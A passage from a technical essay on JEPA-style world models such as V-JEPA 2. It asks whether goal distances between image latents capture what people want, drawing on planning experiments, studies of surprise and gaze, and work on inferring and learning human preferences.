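and the planner minimises the distance to the goal and back. A tipped cup never becomes upright again in the recordings, so its latent ends up far from those of upright cups. With Sense, the failure rate at forty steps was 0%.

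This works because the spill is irreversible, not because it is relevant. People can switch a kettle on and off many times a day, so states with the light on and off lead to each other, and Sense would tend to place them close together. A person who wants hot water would still care about the difference.

### Several possible futures and one prediction

Even if the encoder records the light and the distance gives it enough weight, a planner can mishandle it when the light's state after an action is uncertain. A deterministic predictor outputs one latent per plan, however many outcomes are possible. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that the squared distance from this prediction to the goal latent is, up to constants, the goal latent's negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian centred on the prediction. The planner therefore treats every plan as if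 its possible outcomes were clustered around a single point.

Suppose plan A ends at +1 or −1 with equal probability, plan B always ends at 0.3, and the goal is +1. A predictor trained with squared error predicts 0 for plan A, the average of its two outcomes, although the plan never ends there. The squared distance from the predicted outcome to the goal is 1 for plan A and 0.49 for plan B, so the planner chooses B, which never reaches the goal, over A, which reaches it half the time.

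This happens only with features that the encoder kept. If two outcomes have the same latent, averaging their latents gives that same latent. LeCun's case for dropping unpredictable detail is therefore stronger for planners that make a single prediction, but only if the detail doesn't matter.

When a detail does matter, the same arithmetic understates the risk. Suppose a plan puts the mug in the right place but has a probability $r$ of knocking the kettle's switch, which would put its light in the wrong state and add $D^2$ to the squared distance. The expected addition is $rD^2$, but the average prediction adds only $r^2D^2$. At $r=0.1$ the planner counts a tenth of the expected addition, and with V-JEPA 2-AC's median predictions it would count none of it.

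Hu, He and colleagues propose a predictor that learns to remove noise. (They call the model S-JEPA, a name it shares with the unrelated model of Giakoumoglou and colleagues.) The planner adds random noise to the goal latent $g$ and gives the result, $g_\tau$, to the predictor together with the current scene $c$ and the planned actions $a$. The predictor $f$ tries to recover the original, and its error is the cost of the plan:

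$$E(a\mid g)=\sum_\tau \lambda_\tau\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(g_\tau,\tau\mid c,a)-g\rVert^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the noise level and $\lambda_\tau$ its weight. At the highest level the noise hides the goal completely, so the predictor can only output the average outcome and the cost becomes the usual squared distance. With less noise, the predictor can tell which of the possible outcomes the noisy goal resembles. The cost is then low if the goal is one of the outcomes that the actions allow.

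They tested this in a simulated room divided by a wall with two identical-looking doors, only one of which is open. The goal lies just behind the wall, midway between the doors. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for the same trained predictors with each cost function.

| Probability that the upper door is open | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 90 | 76 | 56 | 42 |
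| Likelihood-based cost | 90 | 88 | 87 | 86 |

When it was certain which door was open, the two cost functions did equally well, and the difference between them grew as the open door became harder to guess. When the doors were equally likely to be open, DINO-WM with its usual distance succeeded in 38% of trials. In 24 of its 31 failures, the agent ended up against the wall opposite the goal, a spot that is close to the goal in the image but has no way through to it.

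Missing information cannot explain this result, because both cost functions used the same encoder and predictor. More training would not help either, because the average is already the best single prediction under squared error. The tipped cups are a different case because Hu averaged the scores of the simulated outcomes, not the outcomes themselves.

### Planning with V-JEPA 2's latents

Two of the studies planned with V-JEPA 2's encoder itself.

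Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, trained new predictors on several frozen encoders of the same size. Planning worked clearly better with the image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 than with V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues suggest that the DINO encoders separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and its motion is easier to learn. This is plausible and fits the weak segmentation scores of V-JEPA 2. But changing the encoder changes what the latents contain, how much each feature counts in the goal distance and how hard the latents are to predict, so we cannot determine from this comparison which of the three caused the difference.

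Their comparison of complete systems is less one-sided. In a simulated kitchen, a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 33.1% of trials that involved placing an object, compared with 21.7% for DINO-WM and 30.7% for their own best model, which uses DINOv3. For reaching, the success rates were 16.2%, 19.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. All of these rates varied widely between runs.

Other findings from the same study suggest that the distance itself is part of the problem. Models that accurately predicted long action sequences did not always plan well. Planning improved when the model also received measurements of the arm's position, because small movements near the goal hardly changed the distance between image latents. Without those measurements, the arm in one set of simulated tasks came close to its goal and then oscillated around it.

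Squared distance also consistently beat absolute distance, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses. When Hu, He and colleagues followed the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe with V-JEPA 2's encoder, their planner completed 27% of simulated tasks with squared error and 5% with absolute error. One would expect this gap if absolute differences put small, distinct features at a disadvantage, although changing the loss also turned the predictions from medians into averages.

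Those tasks come from CALVIN, a simulated table with blocks, a drawer, a slider and two lights. For each of 1,011 recorded episodes, the researchers gave the planner the last frame from two cameras and the arm's final pose as its goal. The denoising predictor completed 32% of the tasks with the ordinary distance and 46% with the likelihood-based cost. The gain was 22 percentage points where the possible futures differed most and 4 where they differed least. On a real arm that also used V-JEPA 2's encoder, a regression predictor with the ordinary distance succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, while the denoising predictor with the likelihood-based cost succeeded in 85.

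Both CALVIN figures were obtained with the same encoder and predictor, so V-JEPA 2's latents must have contained enough information for the additional successes. The cause of the remaining failures is unknown. Neither study executed candidate plans in a simulator and ranked V-JEPA 2's latents of the actual outcomes, which would have distinguished failures caused by a poor distance from those caused by poor predictions.

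CALVIN also includes a case similar to the kettle's light. In 70 episodes, the task was to switch a light bulb or a small LED on or off. The planner that followed the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe completed 38 of them and the one with the likelihood-based cost completed 49, both well above their averages over all tasks. But the goal frame was the last frame of a recording in which somebody had just operated the switch, so the arm was probably still beside it, and the planners also received the arm's pose. Copying that pose could be enough to operate the switch, even if the state of the light added nothing to the distance.

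## Arguments and human studies: is the unpredictable irrelevant to what people want?

The planning experiments measured success at tasks researchers chose, which may differ from what people want when they give a robot a photograph as a goal. LeCun's case for leaving out detail relies on the assumption that people will rarely care about the details a JEPA cannot predict. Whether that is true depends partly on what information the model uses to make its predictions.

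### Unpredictable from what?

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned by predicting a hidden region from the patches around it. A model trained on ordinary video might predict from earlier frames alone, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor also uses the robot's action.

Suppose a person at the counter is holding a mug and could put it down in any of four places. To a model that has seen only the earlier frames, all four may be equally likely, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. If a robot is holding the mug and the model also receives the robot's action, almost no uncertainty remains. For any feature $Y$, earlier frames $X$ and action $A$,

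$$H(Y\mid X,A)\le H(Y\mid X),$$

so knowing the action never increases uncertainty on average. It helps most with features the robot controls and hardly at all with exogenous ones, such as where a person standing next to the robot will put a second mug.

The surrounding patches are a different kind of context because they include later frames but not the hidden region's own past.

| Is this feature predictable? | From surrounding patches | From earlier frames | From earlier frames and the robot's action |
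|---|---|---|---|
| Where a carried mug ends up | Often, if the hand or part of the mug shows | No | Yes, if the robot carries it |
| Whether the kettle's light is on | Hardly | Yes, except around the moment it switches | Yes, even when the robot presses the switch |
| Exact positions of the crumbs | No | Yes | Yes, unless the arm scatters them |
| Exact shape of the steam a second later | No | No | No |

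The contents of V-JEPA 2's latents depend on the first of these contexts, because the encoder was frozen before training on robot actions began. Whether a robot can control a feature therefore has no effect on whether the latents contain it.

### The kitchen counter in four cells

The next table sorts features of the counter by whether they can be predicted from the surrounding patches and whether the photographer wants them reproduced.

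| | Wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The mug's place beside the kettle | The brightness of the room |
| Unpredictable | The kettle's indicator light | The crumbs |

The robot trials tested the case of the mug. The encoder records the mug's position, the goal distance falls as the mug's predicted position approaches the one in the goal image, and the planner usually puts the mug there.

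The brightness of the room also becomes part of the goal. If the person took the photograph in the afternoon and the robot works in the evening, the robot can't change most of the difference in light. But if the arm can reach a lamp, the planner may switch it on, although nobody asked for that, because this brings the latent closer to the goal latent.

If the encoder has dropped the kettle's light, the planner disregards it and may knock the switch while placing the mug.

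Discarding the crumbs, on the other hand, helps the person. Suppose the latents recorded 30 crumbs, each in its own patch, and that removing a crumb shifted the 1,408 numbers in its patch by 0.05 on average. Wiping the counter would then add about 2,100 to the goal distance, over seven times the 280 that a wrong kettle light added in the earlier example. The planner would leave the crumbs in place even if that meant getting the light wrong. An encoder that kept every detail would therefore fix the problem with the light but create another with the crumbs.

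### Why most unpredictable detail may not matter

A photograph of a kitchen contains thousands of details that can't be predicted from their surroundings, such as crumbs, reflections, scratches and camera noise. The person who took it probably cares about a dozen things at most, so almost all of the unpredictable details are irrelevant to them.

The details that matter to people also tend to affect other things. A kettle that is on produces steam, an open door lets in light, and people carry a full mug more carefully than an empty one. The theory of predictive closure suggests that an encoder may keep an unpredictable feature if that feature helps predict others.

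Leaving out details also keeps impossible requirements out of the planner's goal. No movement of a robot arm can reproduce the exact shape of the steam in a photograph, so a goal that included it could not be achieved. People's requests are also usually more abstract. Someone who asks for crêpes does not care about the exact path of the cook's hands. In Meta AI's account of LeCun's proposal, an observer can predict that path only a moment ahead, but can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and pour the batter.

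Huang presents part of this argument formally. If a future image $x$ consists of a signal $S$ and noise $N$, a model that predicts the image from its current latent $Z$ is trained to maximise

$$I(Z;x)=I(Z;S)+I(Z;N\mid S).$$

The second term penalises a latent that lacks information about the noise, whereas an ideal JEPA filters the noise out of the target before calculating the loss. But if the future noise is independent of the signal and of everything in the present, the second term is zero for every latent, so it does not affect the choice of encoder. It matters only for noise that the present partly determines, such as drifting clouds, and JEPA training also encourages the encoder to keep that kind of noise. This does not answer LeCun's objection about wasted capacity.

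Some newer evidence also supports ignoring noise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, show that training a JEPA amounts to finding a compact approximation of a table of which observations follow which, given the action. They use this to bound planning regret, which is how far the chosen plan falls short of the best one. In their experiments, predicting latents was more robust than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable and when planning was difficult. A planner with this robustness can still miss an unpredictable feature that somebody asked for.

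In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, the Princeton roboticist who writes as animajumdar (2026) finds LeCun's argument compelling and bets that JEPAs will be a critical part of robotics in about five years. But according to the post, the main unresolved technical question is whether predictable features are also the useful ones, since a constant is perfectly predictable and useless. The post cites DINO's success on many vision tasks as proof that similar training can produce useful features. However, people chose the image alterations DINO learned from, so its features partly reflect human judgement about what to ignore.

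Van Assel and colleagues' theory also requires alterations that affect the irrelevant features. V-JEPA 2 alters its input with a mask, which hides relevant features, such as the kettle's light, as readily as irrelevant ones, such as the crumbs.

### Requests settle what circumstances leave open

Even if nearly all unpredictable details are irrelevant, a large share of the relevant ones may be unpredictable. Suppose a scene has 10,000 unpredictable details, and a person cares about five of them and five predictable ones. An encoder that drops everything unpredictable is right to drop 99.95% of those details, but it loses half of the details the person cares about.

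There is a reason to expect many wants to fall on the unpredictable side. People ask for things partly because others could not have guessed them. The cook knows how to make crêpes but needs to hear which filling the customer wants. If $X$ stands for the circumstances, $Y$ for the outcome the person wants and $R$ for the request, then

$$I(R;Y\mid X)\le H(Y\mid X).$$

When the circumstances already determine what the person wants, the right-hand side is zero and the request adds no information. A request can convey up to 5.7 bits when it picks one card from a full pack, 13.3 bits when it sets a four-digit lock, and 1 bit when it says whether the kettle should be on. Asking for the mug to rest on the counter instead of floating above it conveys practically nothing.

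An example in the animajumdar post unintentionally supports this objection. The post says a robot surely does not need to predict the exact facial features of the next person to appear at the office door. That is true if the robot only has to avoid bumping into people, but if it has to deliver a parcel to a particular colleague, the face may be the most important thing in the picture.

However, the inequality concerns uncertainty about what somebody will want, while V-JEPA 2's training depends on uncertainty about what a hidden region shows. The first can be high when the second is low. It may be impossible to guess where a person wants the mug, but once the mug is there, the model may be able to infer it from a visible handle or shadow even if the rest is hidden.

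The two kinds of uncertainty coincide most often for signs and labels. A kettle has an indicator light because the rest of the kettle doesn't show whether it has just started heating. Tins have labels because tea and spices come in similar tins, and people choose lock codes that nobody can work out from the lock. A sign is most useful where its surroundings don't already give the answer, which is also where it is hardest to predict from neighbouring patches. This seems to me a stronger argument that the overlap is not accidental than the one about requests alone, because it applies to the context that V-JEPA 2 was trained with.

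### A result that stays in view

A defender of JEPAs can reply that a goal may be hard to predict beforehand but easy to predict once reached. Nobody can foresee which card a player will choose, but when the card lies face up on the table, each frame predicts the next almost perfectly. This is a good reply for a model that predicts the next frame. In the experiments with planted cues, a JEPA kept the cue when the cue never changed.

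For V-JEPA 2, the reply works only if the visible region contains information about the hidden feature, because the mask covers the same places throughout the clip. A playing card has its value and suit printed in two opposite corners, so a model can predict one half if the mask leaves the other visible. On a combination lock, three visible digits don't help predict the fourth, so 3.3 bits of uncertainty remain however long the lock stays in view. The model also can't predict the kettle's light from the rest of the scene when the mask covers it.

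The reply therefore rescues the mug, and often the card, but not the features whose whole value lies in a few isolated pixels.

### Surprise and gaze

Studies of eye movements show that people do not treat everything unpredictable alike. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the change that an observation $D$ makes to an observer's beliefs about a set of possible models $M$:

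$$S=\int P(M\mid D)\,\log\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(M)}\,dM.$$

For example, a person may be 90% sure that a kettle is off. If its light comes on and the person becomes 99% sure that it is heating, the surprise is about 3.2 bits, or 3.2 "wows" in the paper's unit. The next swirl of steam may be far less probable than the light, but it causes no surprise because it doesn't change the person's beliefs. A JEPA's training loss doesn't make this distinction, because both events add to the prediction error.

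Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 clips of crowded outdoor scenes, television and video games. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places with more surprise than average. The figure was 84% for shifts where all four viewers of a clip chose the same place. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next-best measure, which detected outliers. Randomly coloured pixels soon stop being surprising, even though they continue to register as outliers.

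The experiment supports LeCun's view that people ignore noise, and also suggests that they notice unpredictable events that are informative. But its measure of surprise was based on simple image features such as colour and motion, and it recorded where people looked, which may differ from what they want.

In *Task-Irrelevant Expectation Violations in Sequential Manual Actions*, people clicked on numbers in sequence, and the font of the number 4 unexpectedly changed.

 

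In this study, participants looked at the changed number for longer and often returned to it after clicking, although the font was irrelevant to the task. Something surprising can evidently attract attention without being relevant to a goal.

*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports that monkeys were more likely to look away from events that were highly predictable or highly unexpected, a pattern already known in humans. This suggests that attention does not simply increase with unpredictability either, although the pattern disappeared in one version of the analysis after the researchers controlled for other variables. None of these experiments involved a choice between two outcomes, so we cannot infer from them how many of the things people want are unpredictable.

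### Wants that nobody states

The argument about requests leaves out wants that people never express because the world already satisfies them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot can still infer that she cares about the vase, because it is intact even though she has been walking around the room.

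Their method considers every path $\tau$ that Alice could have taken to the current state $s_0$, and looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make this state most likely:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0}p(\tau\mid\theta).$$

Suppose Alice would break the vase on half of her walks if she didn't care about it, and never if she did. One walk that leaves the vase intact doubles the odds that she cares, and five independent walks multiply them by 32. If the vase is far from any route she would take, it stays intact either way, so the robot learns nothing about whether she cares. In a test with the vase placed this way, the robot broke it.

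Another test included a toy train that moved along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. Under a comparison method that penalised every change from the initial state, the robot immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing. Shah and colleagues' method penalised breaking the train and gave no weight to its position. A goal distance resembles the comparison method because it counts every difference that the encoder records, whether or not anyone cares about it.

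This study used simulated people in small grid worlds, with features that the researchers had defined by hand. It shows that a scene can contain evidence about unstated wants, but not how often real people have such wants. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-defined features with a learned encoder and recovered skills of simulated robots from a single state. But this version can infer nothing about a feature that the encoder ignores.

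Goal photographs can capture wants that people don't state. A photograph of the finished task will usually show a vase intact even if the person never thought about it, and a vase that has stood in the same place for years is easy to predict from earlier frames.

### Letting people shape the representation

Researchers in human-robot interaction mostly start from the view that prediction alone will not find what people care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers and call it "unreasonable to assume" that the two kinds of representation will align naturally. A robot carrying coffee, for instance, should take into account the angle of the mug and its distance from the owner's belongings. They score the match between the robot's representation $\phi_R$ and the person's, $\phi_H$, as

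$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H)=-\min_F\sum_s\lVert F^\top\phi_R(o_R)-\phi_H(o_H)\rVert_2^2-\lambda\dim(\Phi_R),$$

where $o_R$ and $o_H$ are what the robot and the person observe in state $s$, $F$ is a linear map, and $\lambda$ is the price of each dimension of the robot's representation.

If the latent omits the kettle's light, no $F$ can recover it and the score worsens. But $F$, like a linear probe, can amplify a trace of the light that is too faint to affect the goal distance, so a representation could score well and still work poorly as a goal. The review contains a definition and an argument but no experiment on what people want.

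Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, tested a way to learn from people's preferences. A person ranks videos in sets of three, and training adjusts the latents so that distances between videos reflect the ranking. The robot then earns a reward for behaviour whose latents match those of a preferred video. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal region together because the user disliked having them moved one at a time. With 150 rankings, the method succeeded in about 70% of trials, and no alternative did much better than 10%. With 25 rankings, the method succeeded in about 45%.

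One of the alternatives used an encoder trained on images with hidden parts. Its reward had a rank correlation of −0.1 with the user's true preferences, compared with 0.59 for Tian and colleagues' method. In a simpler task, a reward based on the distance to a goal image rose as the scene grew more like that image, even when the robot had pushed an object through a forbidden zone.

The method changed only the last linear layer of its image network, so it could not restore details that the earlier layers had lost. The "user" was a simulation with a known reward, so the experiment tested the learning method and did not study people.

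*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up with real rankings and a real robot arm. In one task, the user wanted the robot to hold a bag of crisps by its edges to keep the crisps whole. The method generated synthetic rankings from 20 real ones and needed a fifth of the usual human feedback. This saved useful time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. Broken crisps can't be seen from outside the bag, so a photograph of the bag on the table would not show that the user wanted them whole, whichever encoder processed it.

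### Grounding the latents in pixels

Another proposal is to stop the encoder from dropping details. *PAN* (2025) describes a world model that predicts in latent space but learns by reconstructing the next observation. The paper criticises purely latent training for "information loss through unconstrained abstraction", an objection the same project had raised in an earlier critique.

That critique compares two losses. Let $h$ be the encoder, $f$ the world model and $g$ a decoder that turns latents back into observations. If $o$ is the current observation, $a$ the action and $o'$ the next observation, the losses are

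$$L_{\text{latent}}=\lVert f(h(o),a)-h(o')\rVert,\qquad L_{\text{gen}}=\lVert g(f(h(o),a))-o'\rVert.$$

Under certain assumptions, $L_{\text{latent}}\le L_{\text{gen}}+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error from decoding a latent and encoding it again. The latent loss can therefore be low despite mistakes that would raise the generative loss. For example, if the encoder ignores the kettle's light, the decoder can always draw the light as off, and encoding the picture again gives the same latent. The latent loss may then be zero even when the light should be on.

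The critique is right about what latent training can miss, but reconstruction doesn't weight details by how much they matter. If the light covers one pixel of a 256-by-256 image, it makes up only 1/65,536 of the pixels in the generative loss, and each crumb makes up at least as much. The critique's other objection, that latent training collapses, is weak against V-JEPA 2, whose safeguards prevent collapse in practice.

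The paper's best point about relevance is that it changes with the task. In its mountaineering example, a climber planning a route can ignore the surface of the rock, while a climber looking for a handhold can ignore the geography. An encoder that has permanently dropped either kind of detail will therefore fail at one of these tasks. To solve this, the paper proposes a hierarchy of representations, some of them in language.

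### Goals in words

Words can single out the kettle's light, which a photograph cannot, but they leave out the vase if nobody thinks to mention it. *FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen et al., 2026) replaces the goal photograph with a written instruction. A network trained on demonstration videos without recorded actions predicts the latents of the task's next stages from the instruction and the current latent. The system then uses a frozen world model to search for actions whose predicted result is close to the first of these latents, and repeats the process.

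They tested it on ten instructions for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and on 20 destinations for a simulated four-legged robot. It did better than planners given goal images when the goal was far away, and it could learn each kitchen task from only one to seven demonstrations. But they used the instructions as labels for known tasks and did not test new ones.

The instruction also doesn't avoid the encoder's limits, because the planner still aims for a latent. If somebody writes "make sure the kettle is on" and the encoder discards the light, the network can propose a latent in which the arm is at the switch. This works if the kettle is off. But the current latent is the same whether the kettle is on or off, so the robot may press the switch when the kettle is already on and turn it off.

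*JEPA Dots* is a 2026 model that lets the instruction influence what the latent contains.

 

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA Dots*, give the robot two latents computed from a shared image network. One serves to predict what actions will do and never receives the instruction. For the other, the instruction rescales the network's features $F$ before the model summarises them:

$$\tilde F=F+\gamma(e)\odot F+\beta(e),$$

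where $e$ encodes the instruction, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions. If the instruction mentions the kettle's light, training could amplify a feature that responds to small bright spots. This resembles the configurator in LeCun's original proposal, which was meant to prepare perception for the task at hand. The model does not search for actions that lead to a goal latent. It learns to produce actions directly from demonstrations, so the goal distance plays no part.

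The model succeeded in 84.9% of trials on 40 simulated tasks, compared with 68.8% and 69.9% for two systems that learned actions on top of frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoders. The systems also differed in training and image preparation, so the gap does not measure how much detail the frozen encoders had lost. On the ten tasks that share one kitchen scene, where the instruction matters most, the model led the better V-JEPA system by about 5 points (88.5% against 83.3%). It led by 23 points on a separate set of ten tasks, so most of the advantage probably comes from something other than the instruction's influence on the latent.
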